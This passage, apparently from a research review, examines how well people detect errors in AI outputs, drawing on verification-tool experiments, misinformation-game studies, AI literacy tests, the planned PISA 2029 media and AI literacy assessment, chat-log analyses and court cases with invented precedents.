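A tool can do more of the checking for the reader. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they believed was a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was. They also varied whether it came with no means of checking, a small warning icon, an optional button that checked the answer against evidence, or a button that people had to click before continuing.

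People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the common belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a news article from Penn State, adds that the warning icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half clicked when it was optional.

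People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but it takes up everyone's time even when the answer is right. Because the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment has no false-alarm rate. It therefore can't show whether the checking tool would have preserved trust in right answers by confirming them, as a good one should, or made people doubt everything.

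In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong had 15 people judge ChatGPT's correct and wrong answers to health questions, with and without web search results. With the search results, people took an average of 82.0 seconds per answer, up from 38.7. They rejected fewer correct answers but accepted slightly more wrong ones. Only two of the 30 answers were wrong, so the finding about wrong answers rests on very few judgements. It resembles the result of Recchia and colleagues, whose participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.

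The extra time matters more when errors are rare. If checking adds 43 seconds per answer, a person who meets one error in every 15 answers spends about 11 extra minutes per error. If one answer in 100 is wrong, this rises to 72 minutes, even if the person catches every error.

### Skill or suspicion: the dispute over misinformation games

Psychologists have argued for years about whether training people to spot false news improves their judgement or only makes them more distrustful. Much of the argument concerns short online games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which teach players the techniques people use to produce misinformation. The designers compare this to inoculation, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. Early studies usually compared players' average ratings of true and fake news before and after a game.

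*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. When people rate news on a scale, an ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off between "true" and "fake". A person who becomes more suspicious moves along the same curve, while one who gets better at telling true news from fake moves to a higher curve. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any news false but no better at telling the two apart. Four teams that later repeated an early *Bad News* experiment with more true posts also found that the game reduced belief in true posts about as much as in false ones.

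In another article, Higham shows how researchers can mistake greater suspicion for greater skill when they compare average ratings. For example, a reader whose c falls from 1 to 0 while d′ stays at 1 has become more suspicious but no more skilled.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fake items called fake | 31% | 69% |
| True items called fake | 7% | 31% |
| Difference between the two | 24 points | 38 points |
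| Sensitivity, d′ | 1 | 1 |

After the training, this reader rejects more than four times as many true items and is no better at telling them from fakes. Someone who looked only at the difference would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

Supporters of inoculation have since replied with the same kind of analysis and far more data. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford quotes their conclusion that training achieves this "without inducing response bias" and calls the result a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

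The reply has stronger evidence on the average effect of inoculation because it covers more experiments and includes videos. It doesn't show how well a particular game works against a particular kind of news. A player who has learned that manipulative posts use emotional language can easily tell a lurid fake from a dry true report, but may also reject a true report about something upsetting. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same game if they choose different true items, which is why Modirrousta-Galian and Higham insisted on comparable true items.

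This problem is even bigger for AI errors. When an assistant wrongly says that a contract clause is enforceable, it uses none of the tricks that the games teach people to recognize, and its correct answers sound the same. Training that improves d′ for manipulative news may therefore do nothing to help people catch confident AI errors.

Feedback could be more useful, since it doesn't depend on recognising a style. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, took two games and added exercises in which players judged news and learned whether they were right. These players became better at telling true from false than players of the ordinary games, mainly because they recognised more real news. Critics had worried that the games led players to reject real news, and the exercises reduced this problem.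 Feedback also made people warier of a consistently wrong assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### General warnings about AI

Training about AI itself can have the same side effect as the games. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues gave some of 897 Canadian adults information about generative AI, which made news less believable to those adults. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total, some of whom were warned about AI-generated information before they read a misleading article. The warning lowered their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's claims did reduce that influence, but someone has to catch the error before it can be corrected.

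*Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (Islam, Akgun and Billah, 2026) reports a longer intervention with 42 students on a university course. The students used a small language model that made frequent mistakes. One group had to work out an approach before consulting it, another had to evaluate its output afterwards, and a third could use it freely. By the end of the course, students rated the model's credibility at 5.65 on average in the group that thought first, 6.22 in the group that evaluated the output, and 6.60 in the group that used it freely. The group that evaluated the output did not differ significantly from either of the others. Islam and colleagues measured trust but did not test whether students caught more errors, so the lower ratings could reflect only greater suspicion.

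### Do the gains last and carry over?

Most of the experiments with AI tools took place in a single sitting, so they can't show whether people still checked more carefully a week later. In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, repeated conversations with an accurate chatbot left no lasting improvement in people's own judgement. Research on misinformation is more encouraging. Leder and colleagues note that the effect of the games fades quickly unless players do something to strengthen their memory of the training. According to Neuroscience News, a University of Oxford study found that the effect lasts as long as people remember what they learned, and that reminders prolong it. This held for texts, videos and games, so reminders may matter more than format. They also add to the time a short lesson takes.

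Remembering a lesson won't help if people apply it in the wrong place. Within an hour or so of learning about some subjects, Stringham and colleagues' participants became worse at predicting failures in subjects they had not studied. Experience with one model may similarly mislead people about another. A student in the course run by Islam and colleagues said that if small models made things up so often, they couldn't imagine how often bigger ones did. Larger models generally make fewer mistakes, so a student who carried this lesson over to a stronger assistant would reject more correct answers.

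## Surveys, self-ratings and AI literacy tests

Most of the experiments described so far involved a few hundred people, many recruited through Prolific, so they can't show how well a whole population catches AI errors. Polling organisations and education authorities already question and test large representative samples, but their surveys and tests measure different things. A survey might record that our office worker believes they check the assistant's answers, and a quiz about AI might show that they know assistants sometimes invent legal precedents. They may still miss the invented precedent in front of them, and only a test that contained wrong answers would show that.

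### What people say about checking

Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,127 American adults. Only 17% said they consistently check AI answers, although 78.5% said they had made a real-life decision based on information from AI. This is a weak source because it is a marketing firm's press release about its own survey.

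The 78.5% is hard to reconcile with a better survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Of the 5,119 American adults Pew questioned in February, 44% had heard a lot about chatbots such as ChatGPT and 43% had heard a little. Even if everyone who had heard a lot had based a decision on AI, reaching 78.5% would also require about four in five of those who had heard a little to have done so. Clear Spark's respondents may have been unusually keen on AI, or they may have counted the AI summaries in search results.

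Even a sound version of the 17% figure would be a poor guide to the catch rate. Suppose people catch 74% of the errors in the answers they check, like those who had the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. If 17% of adults always check, the population catches about 13% of the errors it meets when the other 83% never check, and about 43% when they check half the time. The 83% would include people who check only the answers that matter, which is often sensible.

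People also mean different things by "checking". Nearly all the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues would have told a survey that they check their AI's work, but they left most of its silent defects in place. Some people may also count asking the assistant itself as checking.

Roughly one in five adults told Pew Research Center that they were highly confident using chatbots. Confidence in using a chatbot differs from confidence in spotting its mistakes, since a person can be good at getting it to write a letter and have no idea whether the letter states the law correctly. In the same survey, about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work, which suggests how many people are in a position to miss errors.

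Another weakness of survey questions about "AI" is that people have different things in mind. When Pew Research Center asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. An answer to "Do you check what AI tells you?" could therefore concern a chatbot, a search page or a voice assistant. In 2026, Pew also changed the wording of its question about how much people had heard of AI. The older version said AI was designed to learn human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". Researchers who want to track a population's checking habits over the years have to keep the question fixed while the technology it refers to changes.

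### How self-ratings compare with results

Researchers can test whether people know how well they do with AI by asking them to estimate their score. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 Americans recruited through Prolific answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult GPT-4o at least once on each. On average, they got 12.98 right, about three more than people who answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study, but they thought they had got 16.50 right.

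| Participants, by score | Number | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second group | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third group | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest group | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |
| Everyone | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |

Nobody scored more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best score. Participants gave about seven wrong answers each but believed they had given three or four, so on average they can't have recognised more than about half of their mistakes.

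Doing the problems didn't make participants' estimates of their own scores more realistic. They had expected to get about 16 right with the AI's help, and afterwards their estimate was slightly higher. They also thought the AI would get about 16.5 right by itself, so they may have judged their own work largely by how good they believed the AI was.

In the earlier study without AI, weak performers overestimated their scores and the best performers slightly underestimated theirs, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. With AI, even the best performers overestimated. Fernandes and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that the effect had disappeared. The overestimates in the table still shrink as scores rise, but that would happen even if everyone had guessed the same score for themselves, and the guesses were close together.

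Fernandes and colleagues reported that people with higher AI literacy judged their own results less accurately. They measured literacy with a 31-item questionnaire on which people rate their own understanding of AI, so the finding may only reflect that people who rate their knowledge highly also rate their performance highly. The result is a reason not to use such questionnaires to find good checkers, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

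*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) supports that warning by directly comparing self-ratings with test results from 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. They rated their agreement, from one to five, with 15 statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". They also answered 25 multiple-choice questions set in realistic situations. In one, they had to choose which of four tasks called for a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its output more varied.

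The test ranked the teachers consistently. Its reliability, by a measure called KR-20, was 0.862 on a scale where 1 would mean that chance played no part in the scores. But the self-ratings hardly predicted the results. Correlations between the various self-rated and tested skills ran from 0.07 to 0.24. Self-rated ability to evaluate AI had a correlation of 0.10 with tested understanding of what AI can do, which means that either one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. Random error in the two scales can't explain this. The usual correction is

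true correlation ≈ observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

and with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.78 it raises the 0.10 only to about 0.12.

A researcher also couldn't correct the self-ratings by subtracting a standard amount for overconfidence, because teachers erred in both directions. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored lower, while another 59 rated themselves low but scored about average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier AI literacy training goes with more balanced self-assessment, but their results fit the opposite view at least as well. Only the teachers with such training included a cluster who overrated themselves, and it contained 75 of the 186. The untrained teachers included a cluster who rated themselves low and scored low, so their self-assessment was accurate.

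The test also had too few hard questions. Zhang and colleagues used the Rasch model, which places people and questions on one scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The hardest question had a difficulty of 1.1, and 19 teachers had estimated abilities above 5. Someone at that level would get even the hardest question right about 98% of the time, so the test can't rank these 19 teachers. They may have known the subject very well, but they took the test through an emailed online form, so they could also have scored this high by pasting the questions into a chatbot.

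How confident people say they are also depends on what the researcher asks. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff on a German campus three times over six months. Participants who had used ChatGPT for a mathematical problem said whether they thought the solution was right and, separately, whether they could prove it. Their confidence that they could prove a solution was 68.1% in the last round. On the hardest problem, this confidence was 13.8 percentage points lower than their confidence that the solution was right.

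That round had only 23 volunteers, so 13.8 points is about three people at most. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and different people took part in different rounds. Their distinction would still be useful in a larger survey, because asking "Was the answer right?" invites people to report their trust in the AI, while asking "Could you show that it was right?" gets them to think about their own ability to check.

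### Tests of knowledge about AI

Despite these problems, most AI literacy scales still consist of self-ratings. In a 2024 review, Lintner counted 16 scales, only three of which tested performance. Researchers have since developed more tests with right and wrong answers, which Zhang and colleagues describe. The Generative AI Literacy Test (GLAT), by Jin and colleagues, covers factual knowledge and applied skills in four areas: understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating with it, and ethics. Markus and colleagues combined material from 15 earlier measures in the AI Competency Objective Scale, which they tried on 514 people.

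Overconfidence can't easily inflate scores on such tests, but the tests may measure the wrong knowledge. Zhang and colleagues object that some GLAT questions concern technical matters such as tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces. A lawyer who has never heard of tokens may spot an invented precedent at once, and someone who knows that language models make things up may still not recognize a made-up answer. In the programming experiment, too, programming skill helped more than experience with AI agents.

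In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) examined whether literacy scores predict how well people do practical tasks. They worked with two groups of 13 people training to operate robots for the US Navy. The course included lessons on how to use AI systems, judge their data and recognise when they fail. The first group took a literacy test by Hornberger and colleagues, and the second took a revised version. Both groups improved on short quizzes about the lessons, but neither improved significantly on the general literacy test.

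Some of the original questions had gone out of date. One assumed that people could recognise an AI by making ironic remarks, and another that people were better than AI at proving theorems. A well-informed person would now lose marks on both. A government that used the same test for ten years might therefore record a fall in AI literacy only because the answer key had become outdated.

After the course, the second group competed against five Navy specialists who had not taken it. One event consisted of multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one question, engineers' maintenance reports were too vague, and competitors had to work out how this would affect a model that predicts landing gear failures. Bogart and colleagues compared how well these scenario questions and the general literacy test predicted performance on the three other AI tasks. Ten people had complete results.

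| Task | Correlation with general test | Correlation with scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and describing images for a model | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Explaining their choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Choosing and labelling data to train a model | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Bogart and colleagues take this as a reason to test people with situations from their work instead of abstract facts. Ten people are too few to establish this idea, though it is plausible. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and only the 0.70 correlation does. Its true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the true value of the 0.24 correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The scenario questions were also part of the same competition as the tasks, so a competitor who was tired or uninterested that week would have done badly on both.

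None of the three tasks required anyone to find a mistake in an AI's answer. They concerned the data that goes into a model, which suits a robot operator but has little to do with how an office worker uses an assistant. It is therefore still unknown whether any AI literacy score predicts a person's catch rate. Giving the same few hundred people a literacy test and a set of right and wrong AI outputs to check would be enough to find out.

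### Reading tests in schools

The largest test of related skills is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for 15-year-olds. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that average reading scores in OECD countries have fallen by 28 points in ten years, where 20 points is roughly what students learn in a year. Success rates have dropped markedly on tasks that require students to evaluate information, reflect on it critically or combine several pieces of evidence.

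These results measure performance in large samples drawn to represent each country's students. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that "hasty reading", in which students answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. A student who rushes through a text is unlikely to notice a fluent false statement, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the reading tasks were not AI answers with errors in them, so the scores don't show how often students would catch such errors. Schleicher links the decline to screen use, less reading for pleasure and changed attitudes since the pandemic, and part of it happened before chatbots became common.

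PISA also asked students about their use of AI, and 46% across OECD countries said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that students who often used AI for learning, and who learned at school to assess the quality of AI-generated information, scored slightly higher in science than those who used it rarely or never. This is weak evidence that such lessons work, because the difference was small, students from better-off families reported these lessons more often, and a science score doesn't measure whether a student can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

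### The PISA 2029 test of media and AI literacy

The next round of PISA, in 2029, will come closer to measuring error-catching. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) presents the first draft of the plan for a new part of the test, Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL). It defines this literacy as the competences people need to engage "effectively, ethically and responsibly" with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. The OECD intends to revise the draft. ACER, an Australian research organisation, will run the test in more than 90 countries and economies.

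The draft divides MAIL into five competences: finding and using digital content, analysing and evaluating it, taking part and collaborating online, creating content, and reflecting and acting ethically throughout. Analysing and evaluating content means judging its purpose, bias, relevance and credibility, whether it comes from people or from AI. The draft's description of a capable student includes tracing an AI system's claims to their original sources and assessing whether the AI has distorted them, which is what the office worker needs to do with the precedents.

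This competence would get about a quarter of the test time, or about 15 minutes per student. OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment*, a set of slides, gives one hour for the whole cognitive test. Only some of the 15 minutes would be spent on catching AI errors, because the suggested tasks have several aims.

| Suggested task | What students do | Relevance to AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the Ad/AI | Decide whether images are advertisements or AI-generated, and explain why | Tests recognition of where an image came from |
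| Lateral Reading | Compare sources and look into their authors and funding | Tests checking, after a request to check |
| Reality and Modelling | Find gaps between a representation and what it represents, including distortions in AI-generated media | Tests detection of some distortions |
| Analysing a text generator's output | Tell accurate responses from wrong or manipulative ones | Tests error-catching directly |

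Recognising AI-generated material is a different skill from catching errors. A student could identify every AI-generated image and still believe a chatbot's false answers, because whether AI produced something doesn't determine whether it is correct. Only one of the four tasks in the table tests error-catching directly, and it appears in the draft only as an example of how the designers might use a simulated chatbot.

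Students would work on an imitation desktop with tools such as a chat program, a browser and AI systems, and they would probably search a made-up set of websites instead of the real internet. This simulation would be a considerable advantage because the designers could give every student the same wrong answer, which Recchia and colleagues couldn't do with a live model. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues also want to score the actions students take in longer tasks. A record of the pages students opened could show whether those who accepted a false claim had failed to check it or had misjudged what they found.

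In the draft's sample task, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends a link to a trending news item and asks whether the newspaper can rely on it. A list beside the message sets out the steps. The student reads the item, searches for other sources, and looks into who wrote them. The student then reports whether the news is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with a link to at least one source and the information that supports the verdict. Before moving on, the student can ask for more time to check again.

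A student who tried this task properly would practise several useful habits, but the task barely tests whether they would notice a chatbot's confident error. The suspect text is a news item, and the manager has already said that it needs checking, so the student doesn't have to notice anything unprompted. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that answers to abstract questions may not match what students would really do. Their sample task could end with students using a simulated AI system to polish a caption for a social media post. A seeded error in that caption would test whether students notice a mistake when nobody has mentioned one.

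The draft names eight things that should make a task harder:

- a complicated or unfamiliar situation
- unfamiliar or mixed types of media
- new tools and platforms
- a need for deeper analysis
- open-ended answers
- realistic detail
- vague instructions
- little guidance

Less guidance and vaguer instructions would bring a task closer to everyday use, where chatbot answers don't come with steps for checking them. But the list of task features leaves out some of the factors that mattered most in experiments, such as how plausible the error is, how much the student knows about the subject, and how rarely errors occur. If the designers don't vary these deliberately, one country's students could score lower than another's just because they knew less about the topic of a false claim.

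Students could also score well by being suspicious. The draft repeatedly recommends scepticism and cites research on psychological inoculation, the idea behind the disputed misinformation games. Jon Roozenbeek, a prominent researcher in that field, belongs to the draft's expert group. The sample task's three verdicts offer some protection, because a student who calls an accurate item inaccurate answers wrongly. That protection depends on how many accurate items the final test contains and on whether the OECD reports false alarms separately from errors caught.

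Fifteen minutes is too short to measure one student's sensitivity, but PISA compares countries and groups, and a few judgements from each of several thousand students can be enough for that. If the final version includes both right and wrong AI answers, it could provide the first national catch rates and false-alarm rates for an age group. The figures would probably not appear before 2030, since the OECD published the 2025 results in September 2026. They would cover only 15-year-olds taking a test at school, so adults who use chatbots at work would need a separate survey.

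## Records of real use: what gets caught, and by whom

National catch rates are still years away, but existing records show people catching an AI's mistakes or missing them. Chat logs show some users questioning an answer, and court decisions describe lawyers who filed precedents invented by AI. These records come from real use, so they avoid the artificial tasks of the experiments. However, most include the catches but not the total number of errors, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

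### Doubt in chat logs

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) counted how often users of its Claude models visibly questioned an answer. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. Anthropic used a Claude model to classify whether each conversation showed each of 11 behaviors, three of which concern doubt about the answer.

| What the user does | All conversations | Claude produces a document, program or similar | Other conversations |
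|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Notices that the AI may lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Anthropic didn't record which answers were wrong, so the 8.7% is not a catch rate. A user who challenges a correct answer counts the same as one who catches an error. Someone who looks up a precedent in another browser tab, or quietly decides not to use the answer, counts as not checking.

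Many conversations also contain nothing worth checking. *WildClaims* (2025) examined 3,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. It estimates that 18% to 51% of them contained factual assertions that needed verification, or 32% to 76% by methods that agreed fairly well with human judgement. If the same held for Claude's users, and all the visible checks took place in such conversations, people checked something in roughly 11% to 48% of the conversations that needed it. Even that range overstates how much people check, since one check is enough for a conversation to count, and the WildChat conversations contained an average of about 40 factual claims each.

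With a behavior this rare, the classifier's mistakes matter too. Suppose it detected 90% of real fact-checking but also wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations that had none. The true share would then be about 4%, half the published figure. Anthropic found the rates were stable across days and across six languages, but a classifier that made the same mistakes consistently would also produce stable rates.

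Users checked less when Claude produced something like a document or a program, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, or that people may test it outside the chat, for instance by running the program. Users who refined their work over several exchanges questioned Claude's reasoning more often than those who did not (17.9% against 3.2%), so Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation. But questioning an answer also prolongs the conversation, so the two behaviors would occur together even if refining made nobody more careful.

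Other researchers define doubt differently. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of 96 people who used a chatbot through WhatsApp, counted any correction, rephrased question or request for a new answer as doubt. But people also rephrase because they mistyped, and 9% of the questions participants wrote themselves contained spelling errors. The study's rate of doubt therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's to see which users are more careful.

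### Invented precedents in court

Court filings contain many confident AI errors that somebody caught. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually a precedent. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

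Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think this is many cases, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, an article by the legal software company Clio, makes a similar point by comparing 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million filed in the country since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. But Clio warns that the 955 include only errors that someone caught, and that the 40 million include every case, whether or not anyone used AI. The figure is therefore neither an error rate nor a catch rate. It could be this low because AI rarely invents precedents or because people rarely notice when it does.

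The same gap makes it hard to compare groups of filers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 self-represented people and 587 lawyers among the database's 1,492 American entries in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of its 100 entries as self-represented people and 18% as lawyers. Lee cautions that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

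Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and other offices responsible, 90% were lawyers practising alone or firms of up to 25 lawyers. Small firms may use AI more carelessly, or large firms may have colleagues who catch invented cases before filing, which would keep those errors out of the database.

### Who notices, and how late

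The database has no field for who found the error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes discover them. In some cases, an error gets far before either notices it.

A Colorado lawyer found the problem in his own filing before the hearing, but the last of the four steps failed. He didn't alert the court and falsely blamed an intern, according to Vaquill's account of the disciplinary ruling. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case of the six invented precedents, the opposing lawyers and the court challenged the citations. At first, the lawyers who had filed them stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer found six invented cases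 in the opening brief, but later papers from the side that filed it brought the total to 23.

Some errors get past the opposing lawyer. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges, while preparing for oral argument, noticed at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised them. Other errors also get past the judge. Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* discusses a Georgia divorce in which the trial court's order included invented citations from a lawyer's proposed order.

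Later reviewers may assume that someone has already checked. Folsom, who writes a newsletter about law, points to two cases in which invented citations got past several layers of lawyers. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that many of the lawyers in early cases told courts they hadn't known an AI could fabricate information. They had no reason to start checking, much like the participants whom researchers didn't warn about errors.

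These cases can't show how late a typical catch comes, because early catches are the least likely to leave a record. UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review of 520 cases in ten countries, lists several ways AI misuse can stay out of the public record. Court staff or opponents may raise a problem and settle it before the hearing, the final decision may not mention it, the court may not publish the decision, or nobody may notice. Errors that filers catch in their own drafts don't appear there either. Court records are therefore most informative about errors that filers missed and other people found late.

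### Why courts are a favourable case

Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes, since discrediting a brief helps their client, and they usually have the training to find them. Anyone can also look up a cited precedent by its name and reference. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this, made by the non-profit Free Law Project. Public access to court records also helps outsiders find cases. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession gives the openness of American federal court records as one reason why the United States accounts for 319 of its 520 cases.

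An office worker's email about a contract clause has none of these advantages. Nobody gains by challenging it, outsiders can't read it, and its advice may cite no source to check. Courts probably catch a larger share of invented precedents than offices do, although neither share is known.

Scientific papers show what happens when references are easy to look up but no adversary is looking. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched large databases for each title and counted those they could not find. Such failures occurred before language models existed, because of misprints and obscure sources, so the researchers subtracted the earlier rate:

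invented references = references not found − number expected at the earlier rate

Four large collections of papers gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August, the rate was 0.39% on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on a similar site for the social sciences. Most affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, which makes them harder to notice than a paper full of nonsense.

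About 21% of the invented references sent to arXiv never appeared there because moderators rejected the papers. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so most of these were probably stopped only because the papers were weak in other ways. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers from first posting to journal publication. Although references are easy to look up, 85.3% of the invented ones were still in the published versions. At most about 15% were caught, and some of those may have disappeared only because an author cut a paragraph.

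### Crowds that rate AI-written notes

Social platforms record people judging AI output one item at a time. Since 2025, the social network X has let AI systems write Community Notes, short texts that add context to misleading posts. Users rate each proposed note, and X displays it only if people who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. X publishes the ratings, so researchers can count how many AI-written notes raters accepted or turned down.

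Those counts still don't give a catch rate. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and raters on both sides can find a plausible false note helpful. A true note may stay hidden because one side dislikes it or because too few people rated it. To calculate catch and false-alarm rates, someone would have to independently establish which notes were true in a random sample of both displayed and hidden notes.

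### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing denominator without knowing the right answers in advance. Ecologists use the method to count fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose two people check the same set of AI answers separately. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 40, or 30%. If that person also finds 30% of all the errors, the 30 they found must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 100:

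estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so they missed about 42 of the estimated 100. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 12 shared errors, the total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130 because of chance alone.

The larger problem is the assumption that an error found by one checker is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. Some errors are easier to find than others, and two people tend to find the same easy ones. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy and 50 are hard. The first checker finds 70% of the easy errors and the second finds 50%, but each finds only 10% of the hard ones.

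| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by first checker | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Found by second checker | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Found by both, on average | 17.5 | 0.5 | 18 |

Each checker found as many errors as before, but the larger overlap lowers the estimate to 40 × 30 ÷ 18, or about 67. Together the checkers found 52 errors and would conclude that they missed about 15, when they missed 48. Errors that neither checker could recognise don't affect the calculation at all, so the estimate falls furthest below the truth for convincing errors, which matter most.

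A judge usually reads the opposing lawyer's objections first, so their lists of errors overlap almost completely, and the formula would put the number of errors courts miss near zero. For the estimate to work, the judge would have to check the citations before seeing the objections. Comparing two databases of court cases could estimate how many published decisions both compilers had overlooked. It couldn't estimate how many invented precedents courts had missed, because those never noticed by a court can't appear in either database.

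An AI checker could serve as the second person. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-5 on 1,300 legal excerpts, many with planted errors. The system caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its objections were correct. Someone would have to confirm each objection before using the formula, because false alarms lengthen one list without adding to the overlap, which inflates the estimate. The system would also miss some of the same errors that people miss. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, which a hurried lawyer could easily overlook too. Still, it found several citation errors that the filers had missed in real briefs from before language models.

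### Reading a rise or a fall

Recorded court cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models. The number of recorded cases, however, depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = filings with invented material × share noticed × share discussed in a decision × share of those decisions found

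Any of the four could have fallen. The last is especially likely to be incomplete for recent months, as the database's earlier totals show. If decisions in the second quarter were spread evenly, the November figures imply that courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions now listed by 17 May 2026, but the database contained only 1,455 cases on that date. Charlotin therefore added about 175 of them later. The fall from the second quarter to the third is only 59 cases, so late additions could still erase it.

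Earlier growth is also hard to interpret. Among American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024 and 207 from 2025. Some of the jump may reflect the start of systematic searching, since Charlotin created the database in April 2025. He also relies partly on referrals, which presumably became more common as he became better known.

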